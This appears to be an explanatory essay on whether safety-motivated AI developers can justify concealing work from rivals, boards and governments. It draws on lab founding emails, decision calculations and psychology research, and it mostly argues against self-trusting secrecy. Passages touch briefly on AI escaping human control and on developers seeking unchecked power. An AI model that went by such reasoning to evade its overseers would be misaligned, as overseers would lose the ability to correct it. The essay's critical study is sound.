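# Secrecy Justified by High Stakes Among Safety-Motivated AI Developers

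## The argument from high stakes to secrecy

Some developers of advanced AI believe that it could be catastrophic and that they are more careful than whoever would otherwise lead. Some of them conclude that they are justified in concealing their work. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which the AI scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024 to build a safe AI far more capable than any person, is unusually closed. *This Scientist Left OpenAI Last Year*, by the blogger lennxa, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that SSI discourages its roughly 20 employees from mentioning the company on LinkedIn and tells job candidates to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, a container that blocks signals.

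The argument below concerns labs like SSI, which promise safety in public and let outsiders see very little. But SSI's habits are not evidence that anyone there accepts the argument. The mission statement on SSI's website gives no reason for them, and a start-up that only feared imitators might do the same.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though usage varies. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* uses the term for AI that matches a human on any subject, while the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) uses it for AI that surpasses humans at many tasks, a much less demanding standard. Alignment research tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and capabilities research makes AI more powerful. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information, such as a training method that would let a careless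 lab catch up. A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, for example over days or months instead of decades.

### The five steps

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI could be catastrophic.
2. Someone will build it, whatever we do.
3. We would handle it more safely than whoever is likely to build it otherwise.
4. Disclosure would strengthen that alternative, or let others stop us.
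5. Therefore we may conceal what we are doing.

This is a reconstruction. The founders of the main labs tended to write down two or three of the steps at a time and leave the rest unspoken. (Sutskever came close to the whole chain in January 2016, in an email about how open OpenAI ought to be.)

Premise 1 must claim a real chance that AI will cause harm so large, or so hard to undo, that ordinary duties might give way to it. Lesser harm is not enough, since cars and power stations kill people and nobody infers that a car company's board has a right to hide things. The harm must also depend on how the builder behaves, because if AGI were equally deadly in anyone's hands, it would not matter who built it first. Accepting premise 1 does not by itself point toward secrecy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that the evidence of AI's power and risks has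 become "undeniable", and his leading example is the cybersecurity threat that came to light with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. In the same passage, he lists transparency laws among the measures that Anthropic has backed, and calls them insufficient.

Premise 2 holds only if the outcome would be roughly the same without the group. Other developers must have the money and talent to go on, governments must be unable or unwilling to stop them, and the group's entry must not be what speeds everyone up. The others must also not be far behind, since a gap of thirty years, for example, would leave time to try something other than beating them.

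Premise 3, the responsible-actor premise, is comparative. A lab could be careless by any absolute standard and still satisfy it if the likely alternative were worse. The premise also concerns how the group would act once it had the lead, so its present intentions are not enough, and the people and the arrangements for controlling them have to last. The premise matters most if being first is decisive. According to the Jamaica Gleaner, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified in 2026 that the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage" and a growing lead. A hard takeoff would be the extreme case, since nobody would have time to catch up or to correct the leader.

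Premise 4 joins two different claims with an "or". The first concerns information hazards, where a rival lacks some piece of knowledge, could use it, and would not soon find it unaided. The second concerns interference, where the knowledge may be useless to a competitor but the worry is that a regulator, an investor or a director would use it to halt or redirect the project. The second claim holds only if the intervention would make things worse, for instance because a less careful developer would take over the lead.

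A little algebra shows how the pieces fit. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if we lead and *q* the chance if the alternative leads. Let *d* be the amount by which concealment raises our chance of leading at the alternative's expense, and *L* the size of the loss. Concealment then averts an expected loss of

*d* × (*q* − *p*) × *L*.

Premise 1 makes *L* enormous, premise 2 ensures that somebody fills the role of the alternative, premise 3 makes *q* − *p* positive, and premise 4 makes *d* positive. Step 5 follows only if the product exceeds all the harm concealment does, including harm to the people kept uninformed, and only if no less harmful course, such as a confidential briefing, would work as well. It also requires the moral assumption that an outcome can matter so much that developers may set aside ordinary duties of openness. This assumption is the stakes-based justification, and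 facts about AI alone cannot establish it.

### Withholding, secrecy and deception

"Conceal" in step 5 covers three kinds of conduct, and an argument strong enough to justify the mildest may be far too weak to justify the others.

Withholding means openly declining to share something. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at first offered its model GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to allow time for assessments of what the model could do. It launched the model publicly on July 9 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). Outsiders could know that the model existed and that they did not have it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, was also open about its policy of not publishing by default.

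Secrecy goes further than withholding and hides that there is something to share. SSI does some of each. It withholds research by not publishing it, but the public knows that the company does research. An employee's LinkedIn profile that omits SSI is secretive, because a reader wouldn't know there was anything to ask about. SSI's Tel Aviv office also has no sign, according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper.

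Deception is causing a false belief. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts an alleged instance from the sworn testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, incorrectly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Altman told the court that he did not agree with testimony depicting him as dishonest, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Nothing in Murati's reported account connects the alleged statement about the legal team with a fear of catastrophe.

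Silence can convey a claim. If an executive has promised to report every safety incident, staying silent for a month amounts to saying there were none.

### The people kept in the dark

A developer can hide things from at least six audiences, each of which could do something different with the knowledge:

- Rivals could copy a method, or simply learn that one exists. In July 2017 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its main early funder, sent colleagues an article about China's AI plans with the comment that "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop."
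- The public bears the risk and could press for limits. It is also an audience that a lab cannot inform without informing its rivals.
- Governments could regulate the project, stop it or take it over.
- Owners, meaning investors or a parent company, could steer the work toward profit or cut off the money.
- Boards can overrule executives and dismiss them.
- Staff can object, resign or tell someone else.

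The information-hazard half of premise 4 applies most directly to rivals, and to the public because rivals read what the public reads. To justify keeping secrets from governments, owners, boards or staff, a developer must usually rely on the interference half, unless those groups are likely to leak. A reason for keeping a training method from a competitor is therefore not, by itself, a reason for keeping it from the developer's own board.

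From the start, OpenAI's founders distinguished between withholding a dangerous technology from the public and hiding it from the board. In November 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that the bylaws require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. When the board removed Altman for a few days in 2023, its complaint was about his candor with the directors.

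### The responsible-actor premise in the founding of the labs

Musk later sued OpenAI and Altman over the company's change from a nonprofit to a profit-making business. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the litigation had already made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with a message Altman sent to Musk on May 25, 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first."

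Those two sentences contain premise 2 and a thin version of premise 3. Altman's case rested on who the alternative was, and he did not yet describe any group as especially safe. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. A month later he proposed that five people (Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz) decide how to use the technology for the good of the world wherever that was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The emails were a pitch to a prospective backer, so they are good evidence of the reasons Altman gave but weaker evidence of his full motives.

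Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI essentially came out of a discussion with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In February 2016 he wrote to his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

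By the summer of 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and they had begun to direct the same suspicion at one another. In August, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis recorded in her notes one non-negotiable demand from Brockman and Sutskever, an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk wrote in September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a sixteen-person board.

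On September 20, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reads the exchange as showing serious doubts about both men. These four had wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, but two years into the project they did not agree on which of them could be trusted with it.

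The two also admitted that they had withheld several important concerns because they were afraid of harming the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners. This was secrecy in the sense above, among four colleagues, and the motive they gave was an ordinary one. Musk replied that this was "the final straw" and broke off the discussions. The full text comes from OpenAI (2024), a post the company wrote to rebut Musk's lawsuit. The selection of emails favors OpenAI, although this one does not flatter Altman.

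Premise 3 appears in its strongest form a few months later, in Brockman's reply to Musk's January 2018 warning that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. Brockman proposed a major expansion, partly on the grounds that "we uniquely are on trajectory to solving safety", at least in broad strokes, within three years. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. He also wrote that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should be unwilling to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race.

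Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* gives the first half of their thesis as the belief that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded labs reach the frontier. Anthropic's own wording describes a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Premises 2 and 3 are explicit in this wording. The forum commenter kouteiheika, who quotes it in order to mock it, objects that the real danger is the rich and powerful keeping the technology behind closed doors. Musk and Altman had voiced a similar fear about Google.

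Hetzner (2024) reported in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* that Sutskever left OpenAI after taking part in the failed attempt to remove Altman, and launched Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. SSI's founding statement names no competitor, but it promises to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead" and to insulate the work from short-term commercial pressures. The second promise implies a comparison with labs that have products to sell. In July 2026 SSI was valued at $32 billion and still had no product or revenue. It announced that month that an investment from the chipmaker Nvidia would let it multiply its computing power tenfold within a year, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported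 that by late August SSI had raised $7 billion and might be close to unveiling its first product.

At most one of these groups can be the safest. Their founding claims do not strictly contradict each other, because each group compared itself with a different alternative: OpenAI with Google, Anthropic with developers less focused on safety, and SSI (by implication) with labs under commercial pressure. If each new lab was safer than those founded before it, all the founders were right when they started. The claims conflict once the labs are running at the same time and each is the other's likely alternative. If OpenAI and Anthropic each hid a method from the other on the ground that the other was less safe, at least one of them would be wrong about premise 3.

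## Why the argument depends on trusting one's own judgment

The formula in the last section, *d* × (*q* − *p*) × *L*, treated the safety gap between a group and its rival as known. In practice the group has to estimate the gap, and if it conceals its work, it relies mostly on its own estimate. A second calculation includes the chance that the group is wrong about itself.

### A calculation with self-doubt in it

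The numbers here are an illustration and do not estimate anything real. Let *S* be the stakes, the loss that the earlier formula called *L*. The letter *q* gets a new meaning: it is now the chance that the actor really is the safer holder of the technology. If the actor is right about that, concealment brings an expected gain of *gS*. If the actor is wrong, concealment brings an expected loss of *hS*, because it helped the less safe party to lead. Finally, *c* is the ordinary moral cost of concealing something from people who had a claim to know it. Concealment pays when

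*qgS* − (1 − *q*)*hS* > *c*.

Dividing by *S* and rearranging gives the confidence the actor needs:

*q* > (*h* + *c*/*S*) / (*g* + *h*).

Take *g* = 0.02, *h* = 0.03 and *c* = 1. The table shows how the required confidence changes as the stakes grow.

| Stakes *S* | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 |

At stakes of 50, an actor with no self-doubt would only break even by concealing, so honesty is the better choice. At stakes of a million, the wrong of concealment adds only 0.00002 to the threshold. High stakes therefore override honesty even for someone who accepts that concealment is wrong, because that wrong is too small to affect the result.

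But the threshold never falls below *h*/(*g* + *h*), here 0.6, and this minimum does not depend on *S*. Two developers can agree about how dangerous AI is, and about *g* and *h*, yet reach opposite conclusions only because one trusts itself a little more. A developer that puts its chance of being the safer holder at 0.7 expects concealment to gain 0.005*S*, while one that puts it at 0.55 expects to lose 0.0025*S*. For the second developer, raising the stakes makes concealment worse, since there is more to lose by helping the wrong party.

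The value of *h* should be higher than *g* because concealment also stops other people from catching the mistake, so a concealed error is likely to run longer than an open one. If the two were equal, the threshold would be one half, and the actor would only need to be probably right. The threshold also depends heavily on how the actor estimates *h*. Someone who thinks errors are easy to reverse might set *h* at 0.01, which lowers the threshold to one third. That actor could conceal its work even while believing that it was probably the less safe party.

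The calculation also favors the concealer by treating *c* as fixed. When the stakes are higher, the people kept uninformed have more at risk and plausibly a stronger claim to be told. If the moral wrong of secrecy grows in proportion to the stakes, so that *c* = *kS*, the threshold becomes (*h* + *k*)/(*g* + *h*) and no longer falls as the stakes rise. With *k* = 0.005, the threshold is 0.7, and the more confident of the two developers only breaks even.

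### What a critic is worth

Suppose two labs are each other's likely alternative, and each puts its own chance of being the safer one at 0.7. These estimates add up to 1.4, but the two chances cannot total more than 1. An outsider with consistent beliefs could put at most one of them above 0.6. Each lab can see that at least one estimate is too high, but it cannot tell which from its own confidence, because the other lab is equally confident.

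An actor could test its judgment by showing its plans to an outside reviewer in confidence. In another example with invented numbers, an actor puts the probability that it is the safer holder at 0.7. The reviewer objects to 80% of the actors who are not the safer holder and 20% of those who are. Out of 100 such actors, 70 are safer and draw 14 objections, while 30 are not and draw 24. An actor who hears an objection should therefore lower its estimate from 0.7 to 14/38, or about 0.37, and disclose. An actor who hears none should raise its estimate to about 0.90.

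An actor who conceals without consulting anyone expects to gain 0.005*S*, while one who asks a reviewer first and conceals only if the reviewer has no objection expects to gain 0.0094*S*, nearly twice as much. The difference grows in proportion to *S*, so higher stakes give the actor more reason to consult. Premise 4 describes two exceptions, in which the reviewer might leak the secret to a rival or might have the power to block a sound plan. Both are possible, but the actor can't infer from high stakes that they apply to this reviewer and has to show it separately.

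If an actor shuts the reviewer out, its confidence stays at 0.7. That confidence may even rise as months pass without a complaint, because it is easy to forget that nobody was in a position to complain. A board that has never heard of a project won't object to it, whether the project is sound or reckless.

The loss *h* is even harder to estimate from inside, because it depends on what outsiders would have done with the information. A regulator might have spotted the flaw, or a rival might have agreed to slow down if it had known how close the race was. Concealment prevents those reactions, so the actor has to guess at them. The colleagues who help it guess are the ones it trusted with the secret, and they probably share its view of itself.

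### Experiments on self-trust

This would matter little if people were good at judging their own trustworthiness. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2017) asked 270 participants to rate themselves and the average person on morality, sociability and competence. Virtually all of them rated their own moral qualities higher than the evidence available to them could justify, and they inflated these qualities more than the others. This bears directly on *q*, though rating oneself as honest on a questionnaire is very different from judging that one's company would handle AGI better than Google would.

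The best-known hypothesis about the effects of such self-trust is moral licensing, the idea that people feel freer to do something dubious after doing something good. If it holds for organizations, founding a lab for the sake of safety might make later compromises feel more acceptable. In one experiment in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) asked participants to fill a job for which the strongest applicant was, in some versions, a woman or an African American. Participants who had been able to choose that applicant were then more willing to turn down a member of the same group for a second job stereotypically suited to a man or a white person.

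Later estimates of the effect were smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found a modest average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. It also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had been filtering out studies that failed to find the effect. *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) applied two statistical corrections for this bias. One reduced the estimate to 0.18, and the other reduced it to a value indistinguishable from zero.

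An influential 2009 experiment by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin found that people gave less to charity after writing about their own good traits, but it had only 46 participants. Blanken and colleagues (2014) tried three times to directly replicate findings from that work, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, and failed each time.

A newer meta-analysis may explain part of the mess. Rotella and colleagues (2025) pooled 111 experiments with 21,770 participants and found a small overall effect of 0.18. It was 0.61 when somebody had observed the participant's good deed and only 0.14 when nobody had. If that pattern is right, people are not mainly licensing themselves by feeling virtuous. They are drawing on a reputation that others have granted them. For an AI lab, the risk would then come less from private self-regard and more from being publicly known as the careful one. (That is an extrapolation,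 and nobody has run the experiment on a lab.)

A separate line of research asks whether people lie more readily when the lie helps someone else. Erat and Gneezy (2012), in *White Lies*, had one player learn the result of a die roll and send a message about it to a second player, who then guessed the number. A wrong guess changed both players' payoffs from a baseline of 20 each. With roughly 100 pairs in each condition, the experimenters varied who gained from a lie:

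| Effect on sender | Effect on receiver | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +10 | 33% |
| +1 | −5 | 37% |
| +1 | +10 | 49% |
| +10 | −5 | 52% |
| +10 | +10 | 65% |

In the rows where the sender gains the same amount, lying was 12 or 13 percentage points more common when the lie helped the receiver instead of hurting them. A third of senders lied even at a small cost to themselves. But about a third refused to lie when both sides would have gained 10, so a good cause does not remove everyone's reluctance. The experimenters also told the senders that the lie would help. An executive who misleads a board for humanity's sake is not obviously helping the board, and has to judge alone whether the lie will help anyone. The calculation above suggests that this judgment is where things go wrong.

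People in groups influence one another too. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, paid pairs of players when both reported the same die roll. The pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time, though honest pairs would match only about 17% of the time. Leib and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants across 21 broadly similar tasks. Participants lied more when their partners lied and as the task went on, but less when lying harmed a third party. That last result should reassure us a little about outright fraud, but less about a team that sincerely believes third parties will benefit.

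The closest research to the problem of the missing critic is on willful ignorance. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) analyzed 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants who could learn, usually for free and with one click, how their choice would affect someone else. About 40% chose not to. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them.

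These findings probably apply in part to people running AI companies, but it is unclear whether executives would be more or less honest than the participants. Most participants were students or online volunteers playing anonymously for small sums. Executives have lawyers, reputations and long relationships with the people they might deceive, which could make them more honest. They also have much more to gain and years in which to convince themselves that deception is justified. Leib and colleagues found more dishonesty when the incentives were higher but less in the field than in the laboratory, so their results support opposite predictions about executives.

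Experiments on professionals have had mixed results. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large international bank to report coin tosses for money. Employees who had been reminded of their profession reported winning tosses 58.2% of the time, against 51.6% for the others. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the test with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and did not find the same effect. If results from one set of bankers don't hold for another, nobody should be confident that results from undergraduates apply to the head of an AI lab. The experiments give a developer good reason to discount its own confidence, but they are not evidence that any particular executive has deceived anyone.

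### Warnings from inside the safety community

People who worry about AI catastrophe saw this problem early. In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that humans may have evolved to believe sincerely that they would rule better than the corrupt people in charge, and then to serve themselves once in power. On this account, would-be rulers need not be lying at any point, because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants.

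If so, the thought "it would be best for everyone if I took control" is poor evidence that it would be. Yudkowsky proposed a rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so seems to benefit the tribe. He still judged acts by their consequences, but argued that agents who run on "corrupted hardware" get better consequences by following the rule than by making exceptions whenever one looks justified.

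He applied this to the philosopher's thought experiment in which killing one innocent person will certainly save five. He answered that he could not have the certainty the example stipulates. He allowed that an artificial mind without the human flaw might rightly act differently, but he did not claim the same permission for himself.

The evolutionary story is speculative, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The argument only requires that sincere confidence be about as common among people who are wrong as among people who are right. Suppose 90% of the actors who are safer believe that they are, and so do 80% of those who are not. Starting from even odds, learning that an actor believes it is safer raises its *q* only from 0.50 to 0.53. The actor's own conviction, however strong, should not raise *q* much further than that.

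Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion in *Integrity for Consequentialists* (2016), though his main concern was not bad judgment. He proposed that a person deciding whether to do something should count both the effects of the act and the effects of other people having expected it, because people decide whether to cooperate with someone partly by guessing what that person would do.

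Suppose a lab would deceive a government to prevent a catastrophe but never over small matters. An official who understands this cannot rely on the lab's assurances about catastrophic risk, which are the only ones the official really needs. The policy therefore damages the lab's credibility even in years when the lab tells the truth. In the calculation, *c* is then much larger than the harm from one lie, and it grows with the stakes, like the *kS* above.

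Christiano's argument is weaker when others cannot tell what sort of actor they are dealing with, because a really good liar can benefit from betraying their trust without losing it. But the actor would again have to judge its own case, and people are often wrong when they think nobody will ever find out. Yudkowsky's rule covers part of the gap, since it applies to power-seeking actors who expect never to be discovered.

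### The cost of never trusting oneself

A serious reply to all this is that modesty could mean a terrible loss. In the illustration, the developer at 0.7 who refuses to conceal gives up an expected 0.005*S*, and *S* may be the future of humanity. Deference also requires judgment, since somebody has to decide whether to defer to a board, a government or a rival. Yudkowsky himself argued in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) against always deferring to established opinion, on the ground that institutions sometimes fail in ways an outsider can see.

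The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is the usual example. In September 1983, his computers reported incoming American missiles, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right, but he said years later that he had never been sure. He acted on his own judgment, conveyed more confidence than he had, and possibly prevented a nuclear war. Anyone who thinks people must always be candid with their overseers has to explain what Petrov should have done.

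I think the best response is that Petrov had minutes, and no one to consult who knew more than he did. AI developers plan their concealment over months or years, and there is nearly always someone they could ask. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's warnings are also compatible with a great deal of independent action. A researcher can found a company, refuse to publish a dangerous result, or resign and explain why, and other people can see each of these choices and object to it. The warnings count against acting on one's own judgment while removing other people's chance to correct it. Developers have a further reason for caution when several groups could each take the same step alone, because the most optimistic group is the most likely to take it. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse.

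A narrow exception remains when there is a real information hazard, no time, and no reviewer who could keep the information secret. A developer can wrongly believe it is in this situation, but such situations can still occur.

### The dispute over Anthropic

The responsible-actor premise became the subject of a public quarrel in November 2026. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using a safety brand to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater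 good".

The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan, along with Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. By November 24 there were more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Some lead AI companies of their own, so not all are disinterested.

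CAIS backed the statement with more specific charges, reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). It said that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. These charges are mostly about racing and broken promises, and include no allegation that Anthropic hid research to avert a catastrophe. They connect to concealment through premise 3. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

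The statement and premise 3 could both be true, though, because a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires. The blogger Mowshowitz had argued this three weeks earlier in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's claim to be safer than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, grades AI companies on their safety practices using public data and information that the companies supply. In its 2026 index, Anthropic came first of nine companies with a score of 2.66, a C+, and led five of the six categories, as MIT Sloan ME reported. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F, with scores of 0.65 or less. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, both signed the statement, so this support comes from people who think Anthropic is not safe. But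 the index grades present practices, and premise 3 is also about what a company would do with a decisive lead.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amodei's fullest defense of the premise, which he made four weeks before the statement in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for everyone. He listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. For example, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but let only a small group of partners working on cyber defense use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks and made the models generally available. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. He also conceded that the company could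 have handled some of Calvin's points better.

Decisions like these are better evidence than a mission statement, because a company that cared only about winning would be less likely to make them. Still, Amodei chose these nine examples himself, and a fair test would also count the decisions that went the other way.

Amodei also said that the strategy works only if the company pursuing it is at the frontier. This condition troubles Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh argues that if employees think Anthropic is likelier than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. In Zarkesh's account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all,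 then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable.

The letter is one person's account. Zarkesh does not accuse anyone of bad faith, and is confident that Amodei cares immensely about the world. The mechanism resembles Yudkowsky's, in which people go wrong because they are sincere. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a summary on the Chinese news site DoNews, highlights two further points from the letter. One is that biases are harder to notice among intelligent, well-meaning people who share them. The other is that when OpenAI published data on how its models' errors fell during training, people at Anthropic were quicker to see a competitive tactic than a sincere attempt at cooperation. If OpenAI were serious about safety, Anthropic would have to reconsider whether its own acceleration was helping. A lab in that position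 has a reason to underrate its rival, and doing so raises its estimate of *q*.

Another departure shows how a critic's message can be misstated. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that both companies were more focused on beating each other and global competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026). Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that Amodei then told an interviewer that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic (*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res, 2026). Coxon rejected that reading almost immediately. Nothing here establishes why Amodei read the criticism that way, but Coxon could correct him only because it was public.

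Soares, who also signed the statement, does not claim to know whether someone is right to build a dangerous technology because they would build it more safely than others. He argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to. This challenges the idea that premise 2 is a fixed fact. It implies that a company claiming it cannot stop the race should be working as hard as it can to make stopping possible.

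In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the forum writer CA23 (2026) disputes the size of the gain. CA23 reads Anthropic's conduct as a plan to race to the most capable AI it can control and then spend its lead on alignment research, and expects that lead to be less than a month. In the illustration, a shorter lead means a smaller *g*, and reducing *g* from 0.02 to 0.005 with *h* unchanged raises the confidence needed from 0.60 to 0.86. CA23 also grants that Anthropic's models seem better behaved than OpenAI's and that the company has probably improved its competitors' safety practices. Those are reasons for a higher *q* and a higher *g*, but nobody in the dispute has quantified them.

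Amodei spoke to CNBC the day after the statement appeared. In the remarks quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, he did not answer it directly, but he called the pull between safety and advancement one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared recent progress to a car that could suddenly do 200 miles an hour instead of 60. He said Anthropic's approach was to drive at perhaps 90 and use the rest of the surplus to build the model in the right way. His critics would like people outside the company to be able to check how fast it is moving.

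## A research institute that stopped publishing by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its research to itself, and explained its reasons at length. Outsiders can use Anthropic's models, but MIRI had no product for them to test. Two years later, MIRI said that the main project it had been keeping private had largely failed. Because MIRI had no customers or investors, commercial motives complicate its case much less than they do at the big labs.

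### What the policy covered

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced the change in a post he wrote with other staff. Soares (2018) used "nondisclosed-by-default" to mean that most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. He didn't specify who would make that decision.

Anyone at MIRI who wanted to release a result now had to justify doing so, and showing that the result was harmless would not usually be enough. Most research institutes instead expect people to explain why they want to hold a result back.

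MIRI withheld research under a policy that anyone could read. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described it as the first prominent AI research group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step seemed useful, if only because it would generate data about its consequences.

MIRI's research was unusual in that its staff wanted to clear up basic confusions about what it means for a machine to "optimize" something, or for a person to "aim" a machine at a goal. Soares called this deconfusion and gave infinity as an example. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can avoid that confusion by learning concepts developed since then.

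In 2017 MIRI had started a program to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains modern neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers little by little to reduce errors. MIRI hoped that systems built on different foundations would be easier to understand and align. Soares gave no technical details, but he said that staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language popular with theorists, and that their systems would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon.

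### Haste, danger and focus

MIRI was in a hurry. Its leaders saw AGI as a likely cause of existential catastrophe, and the speed of recent progress worried many of the staff. They thought they would reach the important insights sooner if they spent their time on research instead of explaining it. This reason depends on the stakes, because people without a deadline have time to write papers. But it only justifies not polishing and presenting results, not stopping an interested colleague from reading the notes.

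Soares also doubted that outsiders would get much from the notes. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries in electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip Faraday's notes and wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's research was at the Faraday stage at best. Even finished work such as logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, was of no practical use to most AI researchers, and people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them. This argument doesn't depend on the risk of catastrophe and could apply to unfinished work in other fields.

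Publishing insights about alignment could endanger the world if they also sped up capabilities research. Soares used two analogies from mathematics, one of which was interval arithmetic. An ordinary program takes the square root of 4 and returns 2. If the 4 came from a measurement that might be off by 0.1, interval arithmetic takes the square root of the whole range from 3.9 to 4.1 and returns roughly 1.97 to 2.03. This guarantees a limit on the error but doesn't make computers any faster. If insights about alignment are like this, they make AI safer without making it more powerful, and Soares agreed that MIRI should then spread them as widely as possible.

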